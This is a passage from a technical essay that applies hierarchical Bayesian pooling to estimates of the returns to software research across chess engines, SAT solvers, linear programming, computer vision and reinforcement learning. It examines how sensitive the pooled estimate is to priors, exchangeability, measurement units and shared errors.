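| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.29 (0.64 to 2.60) | 54%, 72% |

The estimate for SAT solvers moves furthest, by 1.1 of its own standard errors, so a cap like the one for Clemente would affect it first. The vision estimate hardly moves, even though more than a third of the weight is on the shared mean, because it was already close to that mean. The estimates for reinforcement learning and vision start 10% apart and end up almost equal.

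Linear programming is the oddest case. The probability that its r exceeds 1 rises from slightly above 50% to 72% without any new data on it. All of the change comes from the other four domains and the assumption that they are relevant to linear programming.

For the two AI domains, pooling mainly narrows the interval. In reinforcement learning, the top of the published 90% interval is 8 times the bottom, and pooling reduces this ratio to 3.7. In vision, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 2.5.

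The model also predicts r for a software domain with no data. That domain's true log r would be a new draw from the shared distribution, so the variance of the prediction is τ² (0.181) plus the variance of the estimate of μ (0.075). The median is again 1.36, with a 90% interval from 0.59 to 3.12 and a probability of about 73% that r exceeds 1. The centre of the distribution has a narrower interval, from 0.87 to 2.13, and an 87% probability of lying above 1. Data from enough domains would make the estimate of the centre precise, but the interval for a new domain would still have to cover the spread τ.

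### Weak points in the calculation

Four of the five inputs are posteriors, so each already contains the vague prior on r that Erdil and colleagues used. Treating them as raw data counts that prior four times, but the effect is small. Removing the prior from each of the four, approximated by a normal curve with a log standard deviation of 2.2, raises the pooled r from 1.36 to 1.39.

The other prior in those posteriors, which makes steady exponential growth the typical outcome, is more worrying. The two-level model treats errors in different domains as independent, so they tend to cancel in the average. But a wrong assumption of steady growth could push all four estimates in the same direction. Chess is the only domain with enough data to test the ratio of growth rates, and there the ratio was almost three times too high. If, for illustration, the other four estimates are all too high by a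 factor of 1.5, correcting them brings Q below 4, so the estimated τ drops to zero and the pooled r becomes 0.93.

The log standard errors are also less exact than they look. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, a walkthrough of the eight-schools example, quotes the textbook reason for treating the schools' errors as known, which is that each experiment had more than thirty students. That reason doesn't apply to a domain with one growth rate. The posteriors also aren't normal on the log scale. The middle half of the vision posterior, from 1.24 to 1.60, implies a log standard error of 0.19, while the 90% interval implies 0.33. Calculating the standard errors from the middle halves for all four domains raises the pooled r to 1.45, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.22.

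All of these intervals are too narrow in any case, because they treat τ as known when five domains can barely determine it.

Efron and Morris could check their pooled values against the truth once the baseball season was over, but the true value of r is never observed. The usual substitute is cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest. In the comments on Price's post, an anonymous reader objected that the pooled radon figures might look sensible only because they agreed with the prior. Gelman replied that the model had been cross-validated. The reader then pointed out that the check used counties with more than 50 measurements, whereas pooling matters most where there are only a few. The problem is worse for software, because only chess has enough data to hold some back, and pooling affects chess least.

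### Pooling the raw series

Some of these problems arise because the calculation pools finished estimates. A fuller model would start from the original data: the 255 efficiency values and daily test counts for Stockfish, and the overall efficiency gain and author counts for each of the other domains. Each domain would have its own λ_i and β_i, whose logarithms come from a shared two-dimensional normal distribution:

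(ln λ_i, ln β_i) ~ Normal((m_λ, m_β), Σ)

There is no need for a separate distribution for r. Since ln r_i = ln λ_i − ln β_i, its mean is μ = m_λ − m_β and its variance is

τ² = v_λ + v_β − 2c

where v_λ and v_β are the variances in Σ and c is the covariance. If domains with a high λ also tend to have a high β, r can vary much less between domains than either exponent does.

Each domain's likelihood is a product, over successive pairs of efficiency values, of the same kind of probability density used in the one-observation update. The posterior is proportional to the product of all the domains' likelihoods, the shared distribution, and weak priors on that distribution's mean and covariance, so every prior enters exactly once. Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample from this posterior.

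The noise parameters also need a shared distribution. The units of σ, like those of θ, depend on λ and β, so averaging σ directly across domains is meaningless. The rescaling that Erdil and colleagues used for θ solves this problem because it also turns σ into a pure number.

The shape of the noise is harder to share across domains. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for judging positions, so the chess fit uses a distribution that allows occasional large upward jumps. The other four estimates use normal shocks, which have an exact formula. A single noise model for all five would have to include jumps and give up that formula. It would also have to allow that a jump might have produced part of the gain in, say, linear programming. Erdil and colleagues found that a seemingly small change to the noise model can substantially affect the estimates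 of λ, β and r. They compared a version in which all research done at the same moment shares one random level of productivity with another in which each unit of research gets its own.

Sharing more information between domains could make some estimates less certain. Only the chess data provide a real measurement of λ, 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. The estimates for the other four domains are above 1 and mostly reflect the prior, so a shared distribution would probably pull them down toward the chess value. This would also affect r. In computer vision, if β is 1, r ranges from about 1.3 to 1.6 as the field's starting growth rate varies from half to twice its steady rate. If vision instead has the λ measured for chess, r ranges from about 1.15 to 1.9 over the same starting rates. The fuller model could therefore give vision a wider interval than the one Erdil and colleagues published.

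## How is the spread between domains set when there are only five?

The between-domain spread τ, estimated at 0.43, affects the pooled r of 1.36, the pooled values for single domains and the prediction for a new domain. The table applies five values of τ to the same five published estimates.

| τ | Typical factor between two domains | Pooled r (90% interval) | r in a new domain (90% interval) | Probability that a new domain's r exceeds 1 | Pooled r for reinforcement learning |
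|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.37) | 0.85 to 1.37 | 70% | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.21 (0.88 to 1.65) | 0.77 to 1.90 | 75% | 1.24 |
| 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.36 (0.87 to 2.13) | 0.59 to 3.12 | 73% | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.43 (0.77 to 2.67) | 0.39 to 5.3 | 67% | 1.51 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.46 (0.64 to 3.32) | 0.23 to 9.2 | 63% | 1.55 |

As τ increases, the weight on chess falls, to 24% at τ = 1, and the pooled r rises. The interval for r in a new domain changes far more, with its upper end going from 1.6 times its lower end at τ = 0 to 40 times at τ = 1. The probability that r exceeds 1 in a new domain stays between 63% and 75%, because a larger τ raises the centre of the interval but also widens it, and the two effects roughly cancel. The choice of τ therefore affects estimates of how large r might be more than the probability that growth would accelerate.

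### Why five domains barely constrain τ

Five values are too few to estimate the standard deviation τ precisely. Even if every r were known exactly, the 90% interval for τ would run from 0.65 to 2.4 times the estimate. Much of the scatter in the actual estimates of r could also be noise, because three of the five have a log standard error above 0.43.

The data are weak evidence about τ. Its likelihood, averaged over all values of the shared mean, peaks near 0.43, but the peak is only 3.7 times as high as the value at τ = 0 and 2.7 times the value at τ = 1. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that data in a model of this kind can never rule out a spread of exactly zero, because different estimates are always compatible with one true value plus noise.

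### Leaving out one domain

Without SAT solvers, the remaining four estimates give a Q of 2.84. Noise alone would give 3 on average, so the estimated τ drops from 0.43 to zero. The pooled r drops from 1.36 to 0.97, with a 90% interval from 0.76 to 1.25. The probability that r exceeds 1 in a new domain falls from 73% to 43%.

Leaving out computer vision, reinforcement learning or linear programming makes little difference. τ ends up between 0.49 and 0.59, and the pooled r between 1.35 and 1.43. Leaving out chess, however, also reduces the estimated τ to zero, and this time the pooled r rises to 1.73. The apparent spread is therefore mostly the gap between chess and SAT solvers.

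Of the two estimates at the ends of that gap, the one for chess is better supported. It comes from 255 measured values, while the rate of progress for SAT solvers comes from a remark in an abstract. Suppose the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers has an additional standard error of a factor of two in either direction. The log standard error for SAT solvers then rises from 0.51 to 0.86, τ halves to 0.21, and the pooled r falls to 1.12. Most of the apparent spread, and much of the distance between the pooled r and 1, therefore comes from one roughly measured domain.

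With four noisy estimates, a Q just below 3 is what one would expect if there were no spread in r between software domains, but it would also be unremarkable if the spread were moderate. It therefore doesn't show that the domains share one r.

### Estimates that can land on zero

The DerSimonian-Laird method, which produced the 0.43, sets τ to zero whenever Q is smaller than its average under pure noise. With five equally noisy domains, this happens 59% of the time if τ is zero and 26% of the time if τ is as large as the standard errors. An analyst who uses this zero estimate pools the domains completely and reports the narrowest possible intervals, although the data do not justify them.

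No adjustment to the formula fully solves this. Gelman notes that no estimator of the spread can be both unbiased and never negative. A Bayesian analysis avoids the problem by averaging over all plausible values of τ instead of choosing one. It needs a prior on τ, though, and with five domains that prior has a large effect.

### What statisticians recommend for few groups

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every positive value of τ as equally plausible. Gelman recommends starting with it unless there are fewer than about five groups. With one or two groups, the posterior puts all its weight on an infinite τ, so nothing gets pooled. With four or five, he worries that the posterior's long upper tail will make the estimate of τ too high and leave the group estimates too far apart.

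For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggests a half-Cauchy prior, which has the same long-tailed shape as the priors on λ and β, with a scale that is large but not absurd. He demonstrates this on the first three of the eight schools in the coaching example, where a uniform prior gives a posterior for τ that extends to implausibly large values. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 test points removes most of that tail and barely changes the posterior over plausible values.

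He also warns against a once-popular alternative, the inverse-gamma prior on τ². Analysts often give it tiny parameters, such as 0.001, to make it look neutral. In the eight-schools data, this prior was sharply peaked near zero and pulled the posterior toward zero. A prior that is uniform in log τ has the same fault in an extreme form. The likelihood doesn't vanish as τ approaches zero, so the posterior has infinite weight near zero.

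Later advice favours priors with thinner tails. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, reports a move from the half-Cauchy to a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. A half-normal is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, and its scale is the standard deviation of the full curve.

Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, give the most detailed guidance for cases with very few groups. Their examples are medical meta-analyses, each pooling the results of two to five studies. For effects on a log scale, they suggest judging τ by the range of ratios it implies. At τ = 1, 95% of true values lie between 0.14 and 7.1 times the centre, which they consider quite extreme for a treatment effect. They therefore use a half-normal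 with scale 0.5 for most log ratios, which gives τ a 5% chance of exceeding 1.

Röver and colleagues made an exception for the rate at which untreated patients recover, using a scale of 1 because they expected this rate to vary more between trials. Investigators design trials to measure a treatment's effect reliably, and the recovery rate without treatment is incidental. Estimates of r resemble these recovery rates, because chess engines and linear programming did not develop as repetitions of one experiment, and the measures of efficiency and research input differ between them.

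The next table shows the results of applying four priors to the five estimates of r and averaging over τ. The half-Cauchy prior has a scale of 0.5, which *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) describes as reasonable for log odds ratios.

| Prior on τ | Prior median of τ | Posterior median of τ | 95th percentile of τ | r in a new domain (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
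| Uniform | none | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.32 to 6.7 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.44 to 4.6 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.53 to 3.7 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.57 to 3.4 |

All four intervals are wider than the interval of 0.59 to 3.12 that comes from fixing τ at 0.43. The half-normal prior with scale 1 seems the most defensible here, and it gives a probability of about 70% that r exceeds 1 in a new domain.

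The two half-normal priors differ only in scale, and doubling the scale noticeably widens the interval. The half-Cauchy and the half-normal with scale 0.5 have quite different shapes but give similar results. Röver and colleagues also found in their sensitivity checks that, once they had matched the priors' medians, shape had little effect compared with scale.

Under the half-normal prior with scale 0.5, the data move the median of τ only from 0.34 to 0.39. Röver and colleagues often saw the posterior stay this close to the prior. In one of their examples, two small trials of a drug for children with liver transplants were compatible with any τ from zero to 10 or even 20, and the posterior was almost identical to the prior. They advise analysts to accept such a result in advance, and not to try many priors and then choose among the results.

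They also argue that overestimating τ is usually less harmful than underestimating it, because a larger τ widens the intervals and reduces borrowing between domains. That is only partly true for r, because a larger τ also raises the pooled value. Someone worried about overstating r could not treat a larger τ as the cautious choice.

### Borrowing τ from other studies

An analyst with too few domains can look for evidence on τ elsewhere. Medicine has a lot, because thousands of published meta-analyses each contain information on how much results differ between studies. Röver and colleagues cite a distribution of τ for log odds ratios, fitted to the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, with a median of 0.28 and a 95th percentile of 1.16. A new meta-analysis can use that distribution as its prior.

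A 2026 reanalysis of a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, applied this idea to the extreme case of a single study. METR had timed software developers on tasks from open-source projects, with and without AI tools, and reported in July 2025 that the tools made them 19% slower. The reanalysis aimed to predict what a repeat of the trial might find with other developers and projects. One study contains no information about variation between studies, so all the information about τ had to come from the prior.

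The reanalysis took τ from two collections of randomised trials. One had 276 medical meta-analyses with more than five studies each, and the other had six from economics. Typical values of τ were 0.22 in medicine and 0.31 in economics. For comparison, the reanalysis also used a broad prior based on neither collection.

Under the broad prior, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find an effect from an eightfold slowdown to an eightfold speed-up. When the economics data were used to set both τ and the likely size of average effects, the range shrank to 2.8 times slower to 2.4 times faster. The probability that AI tools slow developers down on average was 66% under the broad prior and between 72% and 79% under the others. The estimate for METR's own trial barely moved. Taking τ from the economics data mainly removed implausible extremes from the prediction, and the evidence on whether AI tools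 speed developers up or slow them down remained weak.

Applying the same borrowed values of τ to r would give a pooled estimate of 1.22 with τ = 0.22, and an interval for a new domain of 0.75 to 2.0. With τ = 0.31, the estimate would be 1.29 and the interval 0.68 to 2.4. These intervals are narrow, but the borrowed τ describes differences between studies of broadly the same treatment, and chess engines and SAT solvers have much less in common than such studies do. According to the reanalysis, its borrowed values may have been too small even for AI tools, because the effects of AI could vary more widely than those of ordinary treatments.

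### Pooling the noise instead

A model can also assume that progress fluctuates in the same way in every field, while estimating each field's rate of progress separately. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and DNA sequencing. Many of the records had only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few to test a forecasting method on any one technology.

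In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Each technology has its own average change and volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. All the technologies share the form of this process and a single number, θ, for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond went back to each past year in turn, fitted the trend to the five latest yearly changes, and forecast the years that followed. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. If shocks do not carry over, the expected squared error at a horizon of h years, in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance, is

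(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used. The h inside the brackets comes from new shocks accumulating, and h²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. The fraction in front allows for the volatility being an estimate too. With m = 5, the expected squared error ten years ahead is 60 times the yearly variance.

The actual squared errors grew with the horizon in about this way but were roughly twice as large. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted errors match the actual ones. After rescaling, errors from all the technologies and horizons followed approximately the same bell-shaped distribution, as the model had predicted. The main departure was that progress beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

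The test was not completely independent, since Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the forecast errors. Averaging separate estimates of θ for each technology gave only 0.25, which was inconsistent with the error distribution. They thought θ probably differs between technologies, but they used a shared value because estimates from such short records were so noisy that a slightly wrong common value would give better forecasts. The same reasoning supports partial pooling, but Farmer and Lafond had thousands of forecasts to check it against.

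A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), applied the same error analysis to Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production instead of time. The errors depended little on which of the two trends the forecaster used. When the forecast from one was too optimistic, the forecast from the other usually was too, by a similar amount.

Noise behaviour seems safer to transfer than r, because a wrong value for shared noise mostly makes an interval too wide or too narrow, while a wrong shared r shifts the estimate. The noise model has also passed a test on later data, and nobody can run a comparable test on pooled values of r.

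Evidence from the 53 technologies could even help with fields that have only one growth rate. Among those technologies, volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement and was roughly three quarters of a year's average progress. With θ = 0.63, random shocks over ten years would add up to about a third of total progress. For computer vision, this noise alone implies a log standard error of 0.33 in the growth ratio, the same as the full log standard error of the published estimate.

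Such a figure needs some caution because Farmer and Lafond first removed 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant, which excluded cases where noise was large compared with progress. Their data are also mostly costs of manufactured goods. Software may be less regular, since they found little sign of unusually large shocks, whereas the Stockfish record contains one.

Shared noise cannot replace τ either. Farmer and Lafond found logarithmic rates of improvement from 0.01 to 0.84 a year and did not pool them. They estimated the trend for their solar panel forecast from solar prices alone, so the success of their method is not evidence for moving one domain's r towards another's.

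## Are chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming comparable with AI?

Every pooled figure so far assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, an analyst has no reason to expect a higher r in one domain than in another. This assumption is hard to defend for these five domains because the fields differ and the published values of r measure different things.

### What exchangeability requires

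Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, gives the formal definition. Quantities x₁, …, xₙ are exchangeable if their joint probability density stays the same under every reordering π of the labels:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

Here x_i is the log of the true r in domain i. An analyst who considers the five domains exchangeable must give even odds that r is higher in computer vision than in linear programming, and likewise for every other pair.

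According to a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti, an unlimited sequence of exchangeable quantities behaves like independent draws from one distribution whose parameters are unknown. This justifies the shared distribution in the two-level model, but it doesn't imply that the distribution is normal or determine what prior to put on μ and τ.

Exchangeable quantities need not be equal, or even similar. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to exchangeable priors for schools because records show that schools differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on Gelman's blog, replies that he had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Wide differences only make τ large. Exchangeability fails when the analyst has information about which schools differ and in which direction, and the post recommends putting that information into the model.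 One commenter added that a close enough look always reveals distinguishing features, so an analyst can get exchangeability only by ignoring some of them.

Knowing which five software fields are being pooled gives a reason not to treat them as exchangeable. SAT solvers and linear programming are mature fields of exact algorithms. The approach that took over SAT solving in the late 1990s still dominates it. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes theoretical progress in linear programming as quite limited, with most gains coming from better preprocessing, faster linear algebra and parallel computing. AI is younger, and growing computing power drives some of its progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that algorithms and the scaling of computing contributed about equally to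 progress in image classification. Epoch AI suspects that better data and scale-dependent innovations are behind much of AI's measured gain, and these have no obvious counterpart in an exact solver.

These are reasons to expect a different r, but the direction is less clear. If progress gets harder more quickly as a field matures, AI should have the higher r for now. Growing computing power can also make r look higher than it is, because author counts leave out research computing, which Whitfill and Wu treat as a separate input. If authors and computing have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas research input, and computing grows twice as fast as the number of authors, the true input grows 1.5 times as fast as the author count. Dividing by author growth alone then overstates r by a factor of 1.5.

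### How r depends on units

Even two identical fields could have different published values of r if researchers measured their efficiency differently. Suppose one analyst measures efficiency as A and another as B = A^k. The growth rate of B is k times that of A, so the Jones law becomes

(1/B)(dB/dt) = kθ B^(−β/k) I^λ

λ is unchanged and β has become β/k, so r has become k times as large. The definition in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes this easy to see: if inputs grow at g%, outputs grow at g × r%. Squaring the output measure doubles its growth rate, and r with it. The input works the other way round, since replacing I by I^m divides r by m.

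Erdil and colleagues choose between an efficiency measure, its logarithm and its exponential by taking the version that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. This rules out logarithms and exponentials of that version but not its powers, because any power of an exponential is another exponential. The feedback loop determines the power k, because A in that loop is the efficiency of running AI researchers, so the natural unit is the cost of running a program.

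| Domain | What efficiency refers to | Research input | Cost of running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | Test runs per day | Yes |
| SAT solvers | Speed, inferred from problems solved within a time limit | Authors | Yes, indirectly |
| Linear programming | Time to solve benchmark problems | Authors | Yes |
| Computer vision | Computation to train to a given accuracy | Authors | No |
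| Reinforcement learning | Amount of experience needed to reach a given score | Authors | No |

Only the three non-AI domains, chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming, have the right unit. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that an r of 1 doesn't always mean much for the AI series.

The conversion could change r a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each fourfold saving in training computation or experience comes with only a twofold saving in the computation needed to run the trained system. Then k is one half, r drops from 1.44 to 0.72 for vision and from 1.58 to 0.79 for reinforcement learning, and the pooled r drops from 1.36 to 1.03. A k above 1 would raise all three. The two AI series cover only training, so they don't help in choosing k.

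In Bernardo's example of a failure of exchangeability, responses to a drug are not exchangeable across patients who differ in sex, dose or ethnic group, but they often are among patients who match on all three. If the five software domains are similarly grouped by type of software, unit of efficiency and type of input, SAT solvers and linear programming are the only pair that match on all three.

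### Differences within a domain

The choice of test problems can change r as much as the choice of domain. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compared the number of samples that different algorithms needed to reach the same performance. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games, every 5 to 24 months on control tasks where the program reads the state of the system directly, and every 4 to 9 months on control tasks where it sees only pixels. With the number of authors doubling about every 18 months, the growth ratio could range from about 0.8 to 4.6. The published r uses a single doubling time of 11 months.

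Koch and colleagues found the same difficulty with their ninefold gain for linear programming. For each problem, they compared the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020. They point out that an analyst can get any speed-up by adding problems that the old solvers cannot finish and raising the time limit, so they analysed those problems separately. They also found a gain of about 50-fold for mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and which several of the same commercial products handle. If the author count for linear programming applied to both, the growth ratio would be 2.7 for mixed-integer problems and 1.5 for linear ones. These ratios for two closely related kinds of problem differ by a factor of 1.8, which is larger than the typical factor of 1.5 implied by a τ of 0.43.

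The SAT figure has a more serious problem, which is that the experiment behind it did not measure a doubling time. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers on a 2019 computer and modern solvers on a 1999 computer, using 200 benchmark problems with a limit of 900 seconds each. The old solvers on the new machine solved between 71 and 93 problems, and the modern solvers on the old machine solved between 77 and 106. These results reasonably support the conclusion that software contributed at least as much as hardware.

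The two-year doubling time borrowed from Moore's law implies a hardware speedup of about 1,000 times over 20 years. But the solvers in the SAT experiment ran sequentially, and a single processor core has not sped up nearly as much. Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain for linear programming by running the same old solver on a Pentium III and on a recent processor, where it ran about 20 times faster. The clock speeds of their two machines differed by a factor of 4 to 5, compared with 5.6 in the SAT experiment, so the hardware gains were probably similar.

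If SAT software also improved 20-fold in 20 years, its efficiency doubled every 4.6 years and the growth ratio is 1.8 instead of 4.17. Putting 1.8 into the pool with the published log standard error lowers the estimated τ from 0.43 to 0.08 and the pooled r from 1.36 to 1.04. These estimates are rough because SAT solvers may use memory differently from linear programming code, and solving similar numbers of problems implies only roughly equal speed. Still, the 20-fold figure is better evidence than Moore's law because it was measured on solver code. It suggests that the highest r in the pool is largely an artefact of the conversion.

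### The Stockfish study

The chess estimate depends on a conversion from playing strength to efficiency. Stockfish's developers publish estimates of how much each version improves its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on game results. A separate Stockfish scaling relation shows how much Elo the engine gains from extra computing time. Erdil and colleagues combined the two, so that a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by

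exp(ΔE / 142.987)

which makes 99 Elo points worth one doubling. The 255 observations begin in 2013, and the daily test counts come from Fishtest, the developers' shared testing platform.

The fit gave β = 0.476, with a standard error of 0.066. Combined with the λ of 0.39, this gives the r of 0.825. The standard errors come from refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the record, with the Elo conversion held fixed. If doubling the computing time added 82 Elo points instead of 99, r would be 1.

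Erdil and colleagues tested whether research input, measured by the number of tests developers run, affects progress at all. They compared their model with one in which λ is zero, so that efficiency improves regardless of input. A likelihood ratio test rejected the simpler model with a p-value of about 0.004. They then fitted both models to the first 80% of the record and used them to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with input, a difference of 2.79 natural-log units. They consider this weaker evidence than they would like.

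The 2020 jump in efficiency complicates the comparison. Erdil and colleagues chose the 80% cut-off so that the fitting data would include the jump. With an earlier cut-off, the shocks in both fitted models were close to normal, and the comparison then depended mainly on which model happened to assign more probability to a sudden jump. The jump also makes it harder to separate AI from other software, because the most striking gain in the chess record came from a neural network. Fishtest counts would exclude any neural network research done outside the project.

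Causation might also run in the other direction. The fit could overstate the effect of testing if developers run more tests when they see promising ideas, or understate it if they test more when progress is hard to find. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through research input. Erdil and colleagues could not find a convincing one.

The inputs also differ, because a test is a computational experiment and the input in the feedback loop is cognitive labour. If the number of tests grew twice as fast as the cognitive labour behind them, r measured against cognitive labour would be 1.65.

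### An error that pooling cannot remove

Stockfish's growth ratio of 2.4 is 2.9 times the fitted r because its growth was far from steady. With an r of 0.825, steady growth in efficiency would have been 19% a year, but the average was 55%. In the fitted model, Stockfish improved quickly at first because its efficiency was still low relative to the effort going into it. The average includes that temporary burst and the 2020 jump.

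If the growth ratios in the other four domains are inflated by the same factor of 2.9, the corrected r is about 0.5 for vision, 0.57 for reinforcement learning, 0.52 for linear programming and 1.4 for SAT solvers (before any correction for Moore's law). If only an average growth rate had been available for chess too, an analyst would have used an r of about 2.4 for it. All five estimates would then have been above 1, which would have looked like independent agreement.

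However, a uniform correction probably lowers vision's r too much. Ignoring random shocks, the chess parameters imply that Stockfish was improving at roughly eight times its steady rate when its record began. If vision also started at eight times its steady rate and had the same λ, its r would fall to 0.8 rather than 0.5, because a fast start matters less after a 10,000-fold gain. Even a fall to 0.8 requires training efficiency to have been doubling every two months in 2012. The same assumptions give an r of 0.53 for reinforcement learning and 0.44 for linear programming, where the gains were much smaller and a fast start would be harder to notice.

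More domains would not help. Suppose that each of n domains has the same error b on the log scale in addition to its own independent error:

y_i = x_i + b + e_i

Only the sum μ + b affects the data, so no amount of pooling can separate a high μ from a high b. If b has variance v and the domains are equally noisy, the variance of the estimated mean is

(τ² + s²)/n + v

As n grows, the term before v shrinks toward zero, but v stays the same. If b has a standard deviation of 0.5, about half the chess discrepancy on the log scale, the 90% interval would still run from 0.44 to 2.3 times the pooled value even with a thousand domains.

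Of the actual five domains, only chess is unaffected by the shared error b. Allowing for an error of this size in the other four raises the weight on chess from 35% to 63% and lowers the pooled r to 1.09, with a 90% interval from 0.60 to 2.0. This is still generous to the other four, because it treats b as equally likely to be positive or negative, while the only available check found a large positive error.

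The estimates for those four also all use author counts from OpenAlex as their research input. If the database's coverage of each field had grown by 2% a year for reasons unrelated to research, correcting for it would raise the growth ratio from 1.5 to 2.1 for linear programming and from 4.2 to 5.5 for SAT solvers. Vision's ratio would hardly change, because its author count grew so fast. If errors like this had a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, four equally precise estimates would carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

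### Repairs, and what they cost with five domains

Statisticians usually handle known differences with a predictor for each domain. Let z_i be 1 for AI domains and 0 for the others:

x_i ~ Normal(μ + γz_i, τ²)

This gives AI and other software separate means that differ by γ, with the same spread around each. Re-estimating τ by the DerSimonian-Laird method raises it from 0.43 to 0.56. The split explains none of the spread, because the widest gap is between chess and SAT solvers, which are both in the non-AI group.

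The mean r is 1.49 for AI and 1.35 for other software. AI's r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 3.3 times that of other software, so the five estimates provide almost no evidence about whether the groups differ. The 90% interval for the AI mean is 0.64 to 3.5, compared with 0.87 to 2.13 for the single pooled mean. An analyst could recover some precision by using a prior that keeps γ near zero, but the width of that prior would determine how much the data on chess engines influence the estimate for AI.

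The predictor's coefficient, γ, would also be ambiguous. Vision and reinforcement learning are the only AI domains in the pool, and they are also the only ones whose efficiency doesn't refer to the computation needed to run the software. γ would reflect both differences, and no fit to these five domains could separate them. Chess also differs from the other domains in its input measure and in having a full time series. Adding a predictor for chess would mean estimating three coefficients from five numbers.

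Another fix lets the model treat any domain as separate from the pool. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, developed the exchangeability-nonexchangeability design, or EXNEX, for trials with a few small groups of patients. They were concerned that ordinary pooling moves estimates for unusual groups too far toward the mean. Their case studies had three and four groups, fewer than the software pool has.

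A typical use is a basket trial, which gives one drug to patients who have different diseases but the same genetic mutation. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, take as their example a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib, in which the thyroid cancer group had only seven patients. For r, the design would be

x_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability π_i

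x_i ~ Normal(m_i, v_i) with probability 1 − π_i

A domain in the pool shares information as before. The estimate for a domain outside it uses only that domain's data and a fixed prior with mean m_i and variance v_i. Bayes' rule updates π_i according to how well each version predicts the domain's estimate, and the final posterior is a weighted mixture of the two versions' posteriors.

Daniells and colleagues report that analysts usually set every π_i to 0.5 because they rarely have good information about membership. They warn that the data then change these probabilities too little, so dissimilar groups keep influencing one another's estimates.

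The same thing happens with SAT solvers. The calculation uses μ from the other four domains, the same τ of 0.43, and, for a domain outside the pool, a prior centred on r = 1 with a log standard deviation of 2.2. The probability that SAT solvers belong to the pool rises only from 50% to 51%, even though their estimate is by far the highest. Their r becomes about 2.6, between the pooled 2.0 and the published 3.5. The membership probability also depends on the width of the outside prior. It is 45% with a log standard deviation of 1 and 67% with 5, because a very wide prior spreads its probability so thinly that even a poor fit to the pool looks better.

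Reinforcement learning's probability of belonging to the pool rises from 50% to 74%, and its 90% interval widens slightly, from 0.74–2.75 to about 0.7–3.1. However, its own data are too weak to show that it belongs. The probability rises mostly because the pool's prediction is narrower than the alternative's. A new AI domain with no data would stay at 50%, so the analyst's initial guess would determine how much its estimate borrowed from the pool.

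Daniells and colleagues propose setting each π_i from the similarity between groups, measured by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They also exclude any group whose result is far enough from all the others. This controlled false positives better in their simulations, but the distance depends on the estimates' precision as well as their values. Chess and linear programming have fairly close estimates of r, 0.83 and 1.08, but the distance between them is about 0.59, almost entirely because the chess estimate is much more precise.

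EXNEX can also have several pools, such as one for AI and one for other software. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) calls this technically straightforward but says it requires choosing the weights and priors carefully. With two AI domains in one pool and three non-AI domains in the other, those choices would largely determine the result.

None of these designs detects an error shared by several estimates, and EXNEX can make the effects of such an error worse. In the calculation above, the membership probability is 78% for vision and 71% for linear programming but only 61% for chess. If the other four estimates are all too high for the same reason, they agree with one another, and chess looks like the domain that doesn't belong even though it is the best measured.

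## Could AI series be pooled with one another instead?

If chess engines are a doubtful guide to AI, an analyst could leave them out and pool only AI series. Several now exist, and some contain much more data than the single growth rates behind the vision and reinforcement learning estimates. But estimating r separately for each series requires both efficiency measurements at several dates and a record of the research that produced the gains, and none of the candidates below has both.

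| Series | What it measures | Observations | Matching research input |
|---|---|---|---|
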